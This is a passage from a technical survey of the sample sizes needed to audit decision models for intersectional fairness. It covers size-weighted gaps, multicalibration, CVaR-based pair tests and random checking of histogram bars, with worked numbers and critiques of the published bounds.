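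The theorem's constants are larger than necessary. For ten attributes, a margin of 0.05 and 95% confidence overall, it requires about 78,000 people from each population. Applying Hoeffding's inequality directly reduces this to about 12,300, or about 21,100 for 20 attributes. To audit a model's decisions, the auditor can compare the people it accepts with the people it rejects, and N is then the size of the smaller group. If the model accepts 5% of people, the auditor needs a sample of about 246,000 to find 12,300 accepted people.

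This comparison is closely related to the size-weighted gap. Němeček and colleagues prove in their 2026 paper that, for any subgroup,

difference in shares between accepted and rejected people = size-weighted gap / (r(1 − r)),

where r is again the overall acceptance rate. The divisor is the same for every subgroup, so both measures pick out the same worst one. Their values can be far apart, though. The difference in shares is four times the size-weighted gap when a model accepts half of all people, and 21 times when it accepts 5%.

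MSD always lies between two other distances. It is at least the largest difference in any single cell, because cells are conjunctions, and at most the total variation, which considers every union of cells. Two models show how far apart these can be. Both make decisions about a population with ten independent, evenly split attributes, one of which is sex:

| The model accepts | Largest single-cell difference | MSD | Total variation |
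|---|---|---|---|
| All men and no women | 0.002 | 1 | 1 |
| People with an even number of "yes" attributes | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1 |

MSD detects a model that rejects every woman, while checking single cells barely detects it because each cell is such a small part of the population. The second model treats every cell in the most extreme way possible, but MSD barely detects it because no conjunction larger than a cell shows any difference.

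Total variation detects both, but it needs a large sample because it covers all 2^(2^d) unions of cells. Under a union bound, the sample size grows with the logarithm of that number, which is 2^d·ln 2. Estimating the shares of all unions in one population to within 5 percentage points then takes about 143,000 people for ten attributes and 145 million for 20. A union bound can overstate the sample needed, but these numbers are close to the 130,000 and 134 million people already needed because of chance differences between samples.

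### What the small sample leaves untested

If 2,935 people are enough for all conjunctions, why does checking the worst-case gap across K equally common groups take on the order of K/ε² people? The two results refer to different errors. The acceptance rate in a subgroup is the joint probability divided by the subgroup's share,

P(D = 1 | g) = P(g, D = 1) / p,

so an error of ε in the joint probability becomes an error of ε/p in the rate. For a cell that holds 0.1% of people, the joint probability is somewhere between 0 and 0.1% whatever the model does. An auditor who wrote down 0 without looking at any data would be well within the tolerance of 5 points.

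If the ten attributes are independent and evenly split, only 4,521 of the 59,049 conjunctions cover at least 5% of the population. For the other 92%, a guess of 0 would also meet the guarantee on the joint probability.

Suppose the auditor instead wants every rate to within η, in every subgroup with a share of at least p. Setting ε = ηp in the earlier formula gives a sample of order d/(η²p²), but this is more than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality also applies directly to the rate among the subgroup's members in the sample. With a union bound over the conjunctions, ln(2·3^d/δ)/(2η²) members are enough. A subgroup with share p supplies about np members, so the auditor needs roughly

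n = ln(2·3^d/δ) / (2η²p),

which is of order d/(η²p). Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, prove a general version that also covers infinite families of subgroups and many models at once. In their theorem, the margin of error in each subgroup depends on how many of its members are in the sample, so one sample gives tight margins for large subgroups and wide ones for small subgroups.

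For ten attributes and 95% confidence, the formula gives:

| Subgroup's share | Expected members among 2,935 people | Approximate margin of error for its rate | People needed for a margin of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,468 | 7 points | 5,870 |
| 10% | 294 | 16 points | 29,350 |
| 1% | 29 | 50 points | 293,500 |
| 0.1% | 3 | no information | 2.9 million |

If there are K = 2^d equally common cells, then p = 1/K and d/(η²p) becomes d·2^d/η². This is again exponential in d, and it exceeds the K/η² lower bound only by a factor of d.

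Checking a subgroup takes fewer samples when its observed rate is zero. If the model rejects none of a subgroup's sampled members, 280 of them are enough to conclude that the subgroup's rejection rate is below 5%, even after a union bound over all 59,049 conjunctions. Tosh and Hsu's theorem includes this effect. When the observed error rate is zero, the margin shrinks in proportion to 1/m, where m is the number of members, instead of 1/√m. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (2026) finds the same 1/m rate for training when a perfect classifier exists for each group.

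### Whether small groups should count for less

The size-weighted gap makes a small sample sufficient by counting disparities in small subgroups for less. Researchers disagree about whether that is acceptable.

Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that some tolerance for small groups is unavoidable, because no finite sample can estimate the rates of arbitrarily rare ones. The survey *Multi-dimensional discrimination in Law and Machine Learning* (2023) adds that the weighting avoids "fairness overfitting", in which a complaint about a single person counts as discrimination against a group of one.

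Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that the weighting discounts minorities, who are often the people most affected by discrimination. In their toy example, a model gives a positive decision to 80% of the majority and 10% of the minority. The size-weighted gap is 17.5 points if the minority is half the population but only 0.7 points if it is 1%, although its members fare just as badly. They propose limiting the ratio between any two cells' rates, which is 8 here whatever the minority's size. They acknowledge that simply dropping the weight would lose the definition's statistical guarantee. Their ratio has the same problem, because it requires a usable estimate of the rate in every cell.

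Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* that a fairness measure should not hold a model to a lower standard for some groups than for others. Size weighting does this, because it allows a group ten times smaller to have a gap ten times larger. With a limit of 0.01 on the weighted gap, a group below 1% of the population has no protection, because even a gap of 100 percentage points would pass.

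They also argue that the weighting discourages data collection. Suppose a model is 85% accurate overall and 15% accurate in a group that makes up 1% of the data. The size-weighted gap is 0.007. If the developer collects more data on this group until it makes up 20%, the gap rises to 0.14 (the paper misprints this as .014), and the model may now fail the audit. This argument works only if the auditor takes the group's share from the dataset. Kearns and colleagues define the share by the population, so an auditor who recruits extra members of a minority can weight them by their census share. That removes the disincentive to collect data but doesn't answer the objection about unequal standards.

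*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* uses two safeguards, and the dispute concerns only one of them. The first limits the audit to conjunctions, or to another family of subgroups with low VC dimension, so an auditor can't define a subgroup as whichever people the model happened to get wrong. The second weights subgroups by size, because some legitimate subgroups have too few members in the sample. With 20 attributes the two problems begin to overlap, since a single combination of attribute values may well describe only one person.

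*Maximum Weighted Loss Discrepancy* (2019) treats size weighting as one option among several. Another is to give full weight to every group above a minimum size, which requires the d/(η²p) people calculated above, with p as the minimum. Multiplying each gap by the subgroup's share p discounts small groups more than is needed to keep the sample size linear in d. Multiplying by √p would be enough, because the margin of error for a subgroup's rate is proportional to 1/√p. A 50-point gap in a group of 1% would then count as 5 points instead of half a point.

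*Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) proposes limiting the fraction of people who belong to groups with a large gap. Decision-makers can interpret this limit more easily than a size-weighted gap, but Himmelreich and colleagues point out that it still permits severe discrimination against a few people. They prefer to test whether the model performs well enough in every group, and they describe two versions of the test. The first presumes the model is adequate until the data show otherwise, and the second presumes it is inadequate. If the required accuracy is 70% and the sample includes 20 members of a group, the first version fails the model only if it is right about 10 or fewer of them, and the second passes it only if it is right about 17 or more. If it is right about 11 to 16, it passes the first version and fails the second. These thresholds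 ignore the correction for multiple tests, as Himmelreich and colleagues do. The second version gives developers a reason to collect data on small groups, but applying it to every cell again requires exponentially many samples.

### Why repairing a model takes more data

If a model fails an audit, the amount of data needed to repair it depends on what the repaired model has to achieve.

Tosh and Hsu study a learner that has a list of M candidate models and must produce a single predictor that does almost as well in every group as the best candidate for that group. If there are K groups, each with a share of at least p, a sample of order log(KM/δ)/(ε²p) is enough, about the same as for an audit. *A general condition for fast rates in multi-group learning* (2026) proves that the dependence on log K is unavoidable, since a learner's error must include a factor of √(log K) even when there are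 only two candidates. The guarantee is only relative to the candidates, so if every candidate is bad for some group, the predictor can be bad for that group too.

The predictor that achieves this is complicated and chooses its rules at random. Tosh and Hsu's simpler method, Prepend, repeatedly finds a group in which some candidate beats the current model and adds a rule that applies that candidate to the group. Its guarantee needs a sample of order 1/(ε³p²), ignoring logarithms. Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan (2026) explain in *Shaky Prepend* that the method needs a larger sample partly because it uses the same data to choose every group, so it can overfit. They add random noise to each comparison, which improves the dependence on ε from 1/ε³ to 1/ε^2.5.

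Multicalibration, a more demanding target, applies to models that output probabilities. A model is calibrated if 30% of the people it gives a 30% chance of repaying a loan do repay, and likewise for every other prediction. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within every subgroup. To measure the error in a subgroup, researchers usually compute the difference between each prediction and the average outcome of the subgroup members who receive it, multiply each difference by those members' share of the whole population, and add up the results. The model's error is the total for the worst subgroup. Small subgroups therefore count for less here as well.

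To audit a fixed model with k different predictions, an auditor can use a union bound over the subgroups and over the 2^k ways of assigning a sign to each prediction's error. This takes a sample of order (d + k)/ε². For ten attributes, ten possible predictions and an error of 0.05, about 17,300 people are enough. *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration* (Shabat, Cohen and Mansour, 2020) analyses the version without size weighting. For a subgroup with share p in which a fraction q of members receive a given prediction, the required sample size is proportional to 1/(ε²pq), because only a fraction pq of the sample is relevant.

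Producing a multicalibrated model is harder. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves that reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε³ people, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as ε shrinks. Earlier methods were guaranteed to work with numbers of people ranging from 1/ε³ to 1/ε¹⁰, and nobody had proved that predictors that use randomness need more than 1/ε². Ignoring constants, 1/ε³ is 20 times as large as 1/ε² for an error of 0.05 and 100 times as large for an error of 0.01.

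The proof constructs a population with m types of people, where m is roughly 1/ε. The true probability of a positive outcome rises in steps from type to type, and a hidden code shifts the steps by about 1/m. A small collection of groups, whose number grows only as a power of log m, is enough to force any multicalibrated model to be close to the true probability for most types, so the code can be recovered from the model. But detecting a shift of 1/m in one type takes about m² people of that type, so all m types together require about m³ people, or 1/ε³.

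An auditor of the same population doesn't have to discover the code, only measure how far off the model's already fixed predictions are. This advantage is clearest for models with few possible outputs. If a model makes about 1/ε different predictions, the (d + k)/ε² bound for the audit also rises to 1/ε³. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (2025) avoids this by testing only whether a decision-maker could gain by adjusting the predictions with rules from a fixed family. This test takes a sample of order v·log(1/ε)/ε², where v is a VC dimension that depends on the family.

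Repair also takes fewer samples when the groups are few and fixed. With three yes-or-no attributes, the learner can predict the average outcome for each of the eight combinations, and the number of samples needed returns to 1/ε². With no groups, predicting the overall average for everyone is enough.

The required sample size rises further when the model has to predict several linked quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's hospital stay. In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) prove that k linked quantities, with k at least 2, require a sample of order 1/ε^(k+2) up to logarithmic factors, which is 1/ε⁵ for the three in this example. Their method needs a sample of order 1/ε^(k+2) + log K/ε² for K groups. For all 3^d conjunctions, the second term is of order d/ε², the same as for an audit of size-weighted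 gaps. In this bound, the extra samples needed for repair come from the precision of the predictions, and the number of subgroups adds no more than it does to an audit.

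## Proofs about bias spread over many subgroups, and whom to sample

Checking the worst-case gap across K equally common subgroups takes a sample proportional to K, because an auditor can learn how the model treats a subgroup only by sampling its members. But if a disparity affects many subgroups, almost any sample will include some of the people affected. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that an auditor can detect widespread disparities with a sample that grows with √K, or sometimes with one whose size doesn't depend on K.

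### The CVaR gap

Monteiro Paes and colleagues apply conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, to the gaps between subgroups. In finance, CVaR is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 10% of trading days. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022), a paper on bounding a model's largest losses, credits Williamson and Menon with proposing CVaR as a fairness measure in 2019.

The auditor first gives each subgroup g a weight w_g, with all the weights adding up to 1. The weights can equal the subgroups' shares of the population, be the same for every subgroup, or reflect a policy. A subgroup's gap, Δ(g), is the absolute difference between its rate and the weighted average of all the rates. Then, for any α from 0 up to but not including 1,

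CVaR gap = (1/(1 − α)) · max over Q of Σ w_g·Δ(g),

where the sum covers the subgroups in a collection Q, and Q can be any collection with a total weight of at most 1 − α. With equal weights and α = 0.9, this is the average gap among the 10% of subgroups with the largest gaps. Since gaps are absolute, a subgroup that the model favours by 20 points counts as much as one that it disfavours by 20.

Suppose there are ten equally weighted subgroups. One is 20 points below the average, another is 10 points below it, six are 5 points above it, and two match it. With α = 0, the CVaR gap is the average gap of all ten, 6 points. With α = 0.8, it is the average of the two largest gaps, 15 points. With α = 0.9, only one subgroup fits into Q, and the CVaR gap is the worst-case gap, 20 points. In general, for K equally weighted subgroups, α = 1 − 1/K gives the worst-case gap. The CVaR gap never exceeds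 the worst-case gap, so if the CVaR gap is 10 points, some subgroup has a gap of at least 10 points. A subgroup can still have a large gap when the CVaR gap is small.

If the weights are population shares, then w_g·Δ(g) is the subgroup's size-weighted gap. But Q can combine any cells, whether or not they share an attribute, so the CVaR gap can reveal disparities that an audit of conjunctions misses. For example, if a model accepts people with an even number of "yes" attributes, every cell has a gap of 50 points, so the CVaR gap is about 50 points whatever α is.

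Other researchers use CVaR to make a measure stricter. *MESD* (2026) examines whether the explanations of a model's decisions are equally stable across intersectional subgroups. It uses CVaR weighting so that a good overall score can't hide one badly served subgroup. CVaR is stricter than an average but more lenient than a maximum.

### Learning from pairs of people

Monteiro Paes and colleagues don't estimate the CVaR gap itself. Their test only has to distinguish a CVaR gap of 0 from one of at least ε, and it does so by estimating the variance of the rates across subgroups,

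V = Σ w_g · (rate of g − average rate)².

If the CVaR gap is at least ε, V is at least (1 − α)ε², because the average of squared numbers is never smaller than the square of the numbers' average. With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this lower bound is 0.001. If the CVaR gap is 0 and no single subgroup has a weight above 1 − α, every subgroup has the same rate and V is 0. The test reports a disparity when its estimate of V reaches the midpoint between 0 and the lower bound, here 0.0005.

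Sampling noise inflates the measured variance, as Lum and colleagues showed, and with few people per subgroup the noise would swamp a variance this small. The test avoids this by looking at pairs of people from the same subgroup. If the model accepts a fraction q of a subgroup, it accepts both members of a random pair with probability q². When the model accepts S of a subgroup's M sampled members, the fraction of pairs in which it accepts both is

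S(S − 1) / (M(M − 1)),

which on average equals q² exactly. One person isn't enough, because a decision is 0 or 1 and squaring it changes nothing. Averaging these fractions over the subgroups, by weight, and subtracting the square of the estimated overall rate leaves an estimate of V. Subgroups with fewer than two sampled members contribute nothing, so the formula divides each subgroup's contribution by the probability of drawing at least two of its members. Algebraically, each fraction equals the squared observed rate minus the usual estimate of its sampling variance, so the pairs apply the same kind of correction as Lum and colleagues do.

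The √K comes from the number of pairs. A random sample of n people contains about n²/2 pairs. If there are K equally common subgroups, a pair belongs to the same one with probability 1/K, so the expected number of usable pairs is about n²/(2K). This is the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for a better-than-even chance that two share a birthday. For 20 yes-or-no attributes, 10,000 people are far too few to estimate any cell's rate, since there are about 100 cells per person, but the sample still includes about 48 pairs from the same cell.

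A few pairs can be enough when the disparity is extreme. Among 150 people spread over 1,024 cells, about 11 pairs share a cell. The model that accepts people with an even number of "yes" attributes gives both members of every pair the same decision. If decisions were coin flips unrelated to the cells, all 11 pairs would agree in only about one in 2,000 audits.

### Upper and lower bounds

For K equally weighted subgroups and a 1% chance of error, Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a sample of order

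√K / (ε²(1 − α)) + 1 / (ε⁴(1 − α)²)

is enough. (Their headline version multiplies the second term by K^(1/3), but their more general formula shows that equal weights don't need this factor.) With α = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the term with √K becomes the larger of the two only above a million subgroups, ignoring constants.

They also prove that any test based on random sampling needs a sample of order

α²√K / (ε²√(1 − α)).

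So no test can avoid the √K when the weights are equal, although the two bounds differ in how many more samples a larger α requires. The proof for the worst-case gap doesn't work here because it lets the auditor know which subgroup to suspect. With so many subgroups affected, an auditor who knew which had high rates and which had low rates could easily tell the worlds apart.

The CVaR proof therefore uses shifts whose directions the auditor doesn't know. It starts with a model that approves half of every subgroup, selects a fraction 1 − α of the subgroups, and shifts each one's approval rate up or down according to a coin flip. Seeing the decision for one person from a shifted subgroup gives the auditor no information, because the shift is equally likely to be up or down and that person's chance of approval is still 50%. Seeing decisions for two people from the same shifted subgroup does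 help, because their rate has moved in the same direction and they are slightly more likely to receive the same decision. A sample of far fewer than √K people contains hardly any such pairs.

Computer scientists had already solved a closely related problem without reference to fairness. *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2016) found the best possible sample sizes for testing whether many probability distributions are all the same. With yes-or-no outcomes and K equally likely distributions, the required sample size is of order √K/ε², where ε is now the average distance from a common distribution. This corresponds to α = 0, so testing even the average gap takes a sample of order √K. *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) points out that the problem is almost the same as testing whether two variables are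 independent. In an audit, the variables are a person's cell and the model's decision.

The average gap is always at least 1 − α times the CVaR gap, so Diakonikolas and Kane's result also gives a test for the CVaR gap, with a sample of order √K/(ε²(1 − α)²) and no 1/ε⁴ term. Monteiro Paes and colleagues add a weaker dependence on α when K is large, and an analysis of unequal weights.

### What the bounds mean in numbers

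The constants in these proofs are too large to plan an audit with, but a simpler version of the test gives a realistic idea of the sample size. Suppose the overall approval rate is 50%, and the auditor counts how often two people from the same cell receive the same decision. If every cell has a rate of 50%, pairs agree half the time. If a tenth of the cells instead have rates 10 points higher or lower, the CVaR gap at α = 0.9 is 10 points, but pairs agree only 50.2% of the time. By a normal approximation, detecting this difference with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of a miss takes about 676,000 pairs.

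| Yes-or-no attributes | Estimating every cell's rate to within 5 points | Pairs from a random sample | Two people from each of many chosen cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 million | about 40,000 | too few cells |
| 20 | 3.7 billion | 1.2 million | 1.35 million |
| 30 | 5.3 trillion | 38 million | 1.35 million |

All sample sizes are given in people, for cells that are equally common. Each extra attribute doubles the number of cells but increases the random sample for the pair test by only about 41%, though the sample still becomes large. The pair test shows only that rates vary, while an auditor who estimates every cell's rate learns much more, including which cells are affected. With 20 attributes, the pair test's sample has about one person per cell, so finding the affected cells would take a second stage of sampling.

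Monteiro Paes and colleagues report that for ε = 0.1, α = 0.9 and an error rate of 45%, the limit with 50,000 people is 2^25.2 subgroups, compared with 2^17.6 for the worst-case gap. This limit, too, shows only which audits must fail, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that an auditor can reliably test a model across 25 yes-or-no attributes. Among 2^25 equally common cells, 50,000 people form only about 37 pairs that share a cell. If pairs agree 50.2% of the time instead of 50%, the auditor's best guess based on 37 pairs is wrong about 49.5% of the time. With 50,000 people and 5% error rates, the simple pair test can handle about 1,800 cells, which is enough for ten attributes but not eleven.

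### Unequal weights

When weights differ, a few heavy subgroups may account for most of the result, and the auditor needs fewer people. The saving depends on a quantity called the Rényi entropy of order 2/3,

H = 3 · log₂ Σ w_g^(2/3),

which measures how evenly the weight is spread. The main term of the sample size is proportional to 2^(H/2) instead of √K. One way to read 2^H is as an effective number of subgroups. It equals K when all the weights are the same and is smaller otherwise. If each of ten independent attributes applies to 20% of people and the weights are population shares, the 1,024 cells count as about 261. If each attribute applies to 5%, they count as about 18.

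To get this saving, the auditor has to sample subgroups in proportion to w^(2/3) rather than w. A subgroup with a thousandth of another's weight then appears in the sample a hundredth as often, rather than a thousandth. This choice minimizes the main term of the error bound. Sampling in proportion to w leaves that term at √K however unequal the weights are, because small subgroups rarely supply a pair. Diakonikolas and Kane's paper uses the same quantity, under the name 2/3-norm, for testing whether data come from a known distribution. They also treat equal probabilities as the hardest case.

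Weights and population shares don't have to match, but an auditor needs more samples when they differ. In the earlier example, nine attributes are evenly split and a tenth attribute applies to 1% of people. An auditor who gives all 1,024 cells equal weight but samples the public at random will rarely find two people in any of the 512 rarest cells. The main term in the bound then rises from 32 to about 1,130. This 35-fold increase is only slightly better than the 50-fold increase for estimating every cell's rate.

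### Picking subgroups first

In the results so far, chance decides which subgroups the sampled people belong to. *Testing Properties of Multiple Distributions with Few Samples* (2019) distinguishes this setting from one in which the tester chooses which distribution to sample. Being able to choose can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. In *Testing probability distributions using conditional samples*, Canonne, Ron and Servedio (2012) studied several testing problems that take at least √N ordinary samples, where N is the number of possible outcomes. When the tester could restrict each draw to a chosen set of outcomes, the number needed grew only as a power of log N, and for some problems it didn't depend on N at all.

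Monteiro Paes and colleagues' version for audits, which they call attribute specific sampling, picks subgroups at random and then draws two people from each. A subgroup's chance of selection is proportional to its weight. Every selected subgroup supplies a pair, so n people give n/2 pairs however many subgroups exist. The required sample is of order

1 / (ε⁴(1 − α)²),

which doesn't depend on K. Compared with the n²/(2K) pairs from random sampling, this gives more pairs when n is smaller than K and fewer when n is larger. That is why it offers no advantage in the table at 20 attributes but needs far fewer people at 30.

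The theorem requires every subgroup's weight to be at most 1 − α and at most a small constant times ε⁴. For ε = 0.1, ε⁴ is one ten-thousandth, so the theorem doesn't cover 1,024 equal cells, which each have a weight of about one thousandth. The theorem needs these limits because the design never takes more than two people from a subgroup, which is too few if one subgroup makes up much of the total weight. The proof's constant is also so large that, with α = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and a 1% chance of error, it guarantees success only with 25.6 billion people. Much of this comes from Chebyshev's inequality, a general but loose bound on random error, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that a standard refinement would reduce the dependence on the error probability. In their simulations, the test worked with far smaller samples.

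The auditor must also be able to find two people from any chosen subgroup, which is a harder condition to meet in practice. An auditor may manage this with a population register or by submitting invented applicants to the model. An auditor who has to screen the public at random will need about 2 million people, on average, to find two members of one particular cell out of 2^20, and the theorem's sample count includes only those two.

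Taking just two people per subgroup is also wasteful, because each further person sampled from a subgroup forms a pair with everyone already sampled from it. Diakonikolas and Kane's bound for testers who can choose whom to sample is of order 1/ε² for yes-or-no outcomes and an average gap of ε, which translates into 1/(ε²(1 − α)²) for the CVaR gap. For ε = 0.1, this bound is 100 times smaller than the one for two people per subgroup, ignoring constants.

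The saving comes from testing a random sample of cells instead of all of them. If a tenth of all cells have a 10-point gap, 30 randomly chosen cells have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating all 30 rates to within 5 points takes about 43,000 people, plus some more to estimate the overall rate. This number is the same for a thousand cells or a billion. If 2% of cells have a 50-point gap instead, the CVaR gap is still 10 points, but the auditor needs about 150 cells and only 70 people from each, or 10,500 in total. A complete test has to allow for both patterns and those in between.

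### Which disparities get through

Now suppose that 1,023 of 1,024 equally weighted cells have almost no gap and the last has a gap of 50 points. The worst-case gap is 0.5. At α = 0.9, the CVaR gap divides that one cell's gap among about 102 cells, which gives

0.5 × (1/1,024) / 0.1 ≈ 0.005.

The variance across cells is about 0.00024, less than half the test's threshold of 0.0005 for ε = 0.1, so with enough data the test passes the model. More data won't help the people in that cell, because the disparity is too small by this measure to fail the model.

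A model could accept half the people in most cells, reject everyone in 19 of the 1,024 cells (almost 2% of the population), and still satisfy the definition, with a CVaR gap just below 10 points. The test is stricter because it relies on the variance, which gives extra weight to large gaps. With plenty of data, it would pass a model that rejects everyone in two cells but flag one that does so in three. It would also flag a model in which every cell is only 3 points above or below the average, although no gap is close to 10 points. The theorem guarantees a correct answer only when the CVaR gap is exactly 0 or at least ε, and a real model's gap will often fall between the two. An auditor would do better to report the estimated variance, or its square root in percentage points, than only a pass or a fail.

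Raising α protects smaller sets of people but saves fewer samples. At α = 1 − 1/K, the main term of the upper bound is K^1.5/ε², which exceeds the number of samples needed to estimate every cell's rate. The pair test's bound is smaller only if the fraction 1 − α contains more than about √K cells, which is 32 out of 1,024 or 1,024 out of a million. Monteiro Paes and colleagues advise auditors to use the largest α that their sample can support. They acknowledge that the test may miss gaps in very rare groups, which they expect to be uncommon in practice, and they call for studies of real cases.

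The choice of weights can matter even more. If ten independent attributes each apply to 5% of people, the cell with none of them contains 60% of the population. If weights are population shares and α = 0.9, this cell can never be part of Q, because its weight is above 0.1, and many of the rarest cells have almost no weight. If all cells have equal weight, this cell's weight is only 1/1,024, and the average rate to which the auditor compares each cell is no longer the population rate. A company that could choose the weights and α after seeing the data could often find a combination that its model passes, so an auditor should fix both in advance.

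The relaxation is easiest to defend as a way to screen for widespread disparities. It suits an auditor who has no particular cell in mind and wants to know whether a model's decisions depend on combinations of attributes. A pass is a poor reason to stop looking when there is a specific concern about a small group, and intersectionality began with such a concern. An auditor with that concern can test the group directly, using 738 of its members for a margin of 5 points. For small cells that nobody has singled out, Himmelreich and colleagues suggest turning their two tests into a range, from the highest performance level that the data can establish to the highest that they can't rule out. If a model is right about 15 of a cell's 20 sampled members, the range is roughly 59% to 91%, which is so wide that the auditor has learned little about that cell.

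## Proofs about checking a random selection of histogram cells

An auditor looking for a widespread disparity can test a random sample of cells instead of all of them. Martinez Matilla and Marecek apply the same idea within a single subgroup. Their auditor checks whether the subgroup's whole distribution of features, such as risk score and age, resembles that of a reference population, and saves work by comparing only a random part of the two distributions.

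### A margin around every bar

Their example uses the COMPAS risk scores of about 7,000 defendants. The scores run from 1 to 10, so a histogram of them has ten bars, and each bar's height is the share of defendants with that score. About 20% have the lowest score and 5% the highest. These defendants are only some of the people COMPAS has scored, so the true shares are uncertain, and the auditor allows a margin of Δ above and below each bar. A subgroup passes if its own histogram stays within the margin everywhere:

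|subgroup's share in bar i − reference share in bar i| < Δ for every bar i.

Martinez Matilla and Marecek call this a point-to-subspace test. The ten shares are the coordinates of a point in ten-dimensional space, and the histograms within the margin form a box around the reference point. The test checks whether the subgroup's point is inside the box.

Suppose Δ is 2 percentage points and 5% of people overall have the highest score. A subgroup in which 8% have it fails, but one in which 6.5% have it passes, although its members are 30% more likely than average to have it. Small differences can also add up across scores. If each of the five highest scores is 1.9 percentage points more common in the subgroup than overall, its members are 9.5 points more likely to score above 5, and the subgroup still passes.

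With age and two more features, each in ten bands, the histogram has 10,000 bars. To avoid checking them all, the auditor picks s bars at random. The subgroup fails as soon as one of these bars is outside the margin, and passes if none is.

The check can therefore be wrong only when it passes, because the selection may have missed the violations. Any violation it finds proves that the two histograms differ by at least Δ in some bar. (Martinez Matilla and Marecek call a wrong pass a "false positive", which in most audits would mean a false accusation.) This guarantee applies only to the histograms, which may be inaccurate if they contain too few people.

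### Theorem 8 and ε-nets

Let N be the number of bars, m the number of features, and ρ the fraction of bars that violate the margin. (The paper writes n for m and ε for ρ.) According to the paper's Theorem 8, the chance of a wrong pass is at most δ if the auditor independently draws

s = O((m log m / ρ) · log(m log m / ρ) + (1/ρ) · log(1/δ))

bars, where O means "at most some constant times". N doesn't appear in the formula. As printed, the theorem covers histograms in which at most a fraction ρ of the bars violate the margin. It should be at least, because fewer violations are harder to find.

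The proof relies on ε-nets, which *Epsilon-approximations and epsilon-nets* (Mustafa and Varadarajan, 2017) introduces with points scattered on a plane. An ε-net with ε = 1% is a selection of these points that includes at least one from every disk containing at least 1% of all the points. Although there are infinitely many possible disks, a small selection is enough, and its size doesn't depend on the total number of points. In the audit, the points are replaced by bars, and the disks by the sets of bars that might violate the margin.

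How large the selection must be depends on the VC dimension of the family of sets, v. In one version of the theorem that Mustafa and Varadarajan give, a random selection of size

max{(4/ρ) · log(2/δ), (8v/ρ) · log(8v/ρ)}

is an ε-net with probability at least 1 − δ. Martinez Matilla and Marecek describe the violations using half-spaces, the regions on one side of a flat boundary. They use one family for bars that are too high and another for bars that are too low. Each family has a VC dimension of at most m + 1, and they bound the VC dimension of the two together by a multiple of m log m. A rule in Mustafa and Varadarajan's survey implies that combining two families raises the VC dimension by only a constant factor, so m would do in place of m log m.

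Even with the smaller value, the formula requires about 33,000 draws for four features, ρ = 0.01 and v = 5. If each feature has ten bands, that is more than three times the 10,000 bars in the whole histogram.

### A shorter proof

Elementary probability gives a much smaller answer. If a fraction ρ of the bars violate the margin, each random draw misses them with probability 1 − ρ, and s independent draws all miss them with probability (1 − ρ)^s. This is at most e^(−ρs), so

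s = ln(1/δ)/ρ

draws are enough. For ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05 that is about 300 bars, whatever the number of features. The exact requirements for a 10,000-bar histogram and a 95% chance of finding a violation are:

| Violating bars | ρ | Independent draws | Draws without repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 29 | 29 |
| 100 | 1% | 299 | 294 |
| 10 | 0.1% | 2,995 | 2,588 |
| 1 | 0.01% | 29,956 | 9,500 |

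An auditor who has checked 299 bars and found no violation can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all bars violate the margin. There could still be 50 violations among the 10,000.

This argument also confirms Theorem 8 for one fixed comparison, because the (1/ρ) · log(1/δ) term is sufficient without the larger term containing m log m.

### What the extra factor could buy

The larger term comes from an earlier use of the method, where it has a purpose. In *Low-Rank Methods in Event Detection*, Mareček, Maroulis and colleagues (2018) looked for unusual days in data from 3,432 traffic sensors in Dublin. They represented each day as a row of 299,430 readings and modelled a normal day as a weighted combination of r typical days, plus limited noise, with r = 10 in their experiments. A new day counts as normal if some choice of weights reproduces every reading to within Δ. To save time, their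 algorithm looks for weights that fit a random selection of the readings.

The free weights make a wrong pass more likely, because an unusual day passes if any one of infinitely many choices of weights fits the selected readings. The selection must therefore include a violation for every choice, and an ε-net guarantees this. The required number of readings grows with r for the same reason that m appears in Theorem 8.

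In the bias audit, the reference histogram is fixed and there are no weights to choose, so only one set of bars violates the margin, and the selection either includes one of them or doesn't. HumanCompatible's published source code for the test still sets up an optimisation problem like the one for traffic, but its only variable is fixed at 1.

An audit could have free weights if the reference population were a mix of groups in unknown proportions. Suppose a lender draws its customers from r regions, and the auditor asks whether any mix of the regions would match a subgroup's histogram. The ε-net argument would then apply, with r in place of m.

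Another possible use is to check many subgroups with the same selection of bars. For a list of K subgroups, the union bound gives

s = ln(K/δ)/ρ.

With ρ = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, about 1,400 bars are enough for all 59,049 conjunctions of ten yes-or-no attributes. With probability 95%, this selection exposes every conjunction that violates the margin in at least 1% of the bars. Drawing new bars for each conjunction would take just as many comparisons, since each would still need about 1,400 to keep the overall chance of a miss at 5%. Reusing the selection saves reference data, because the same 1,400 reference shares serve for every comparison, which helps if, for example, a statistics office charges for each figure it releases.

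The m log m factor can't extend this guarantee to every subgroup. The half-spaces in the proof would cover violations that fill a simple region, such as all bars in which a weighted sum of score and age passes a cutoff, but real violations can occur in any combination of bars. Unless the selection includes nearly all bars, a subgroup's histogram can match the reference in every selected bar and differ widely elsewhere. A company that knew the selection in advance could adjust its data or model to pass, so an auditor should draw the bars only after the data and model are final.

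### Filling the bars still takes people

The auditor still needs data on people to estimate the bars' heights, and this gets harder as the number of bars grows.

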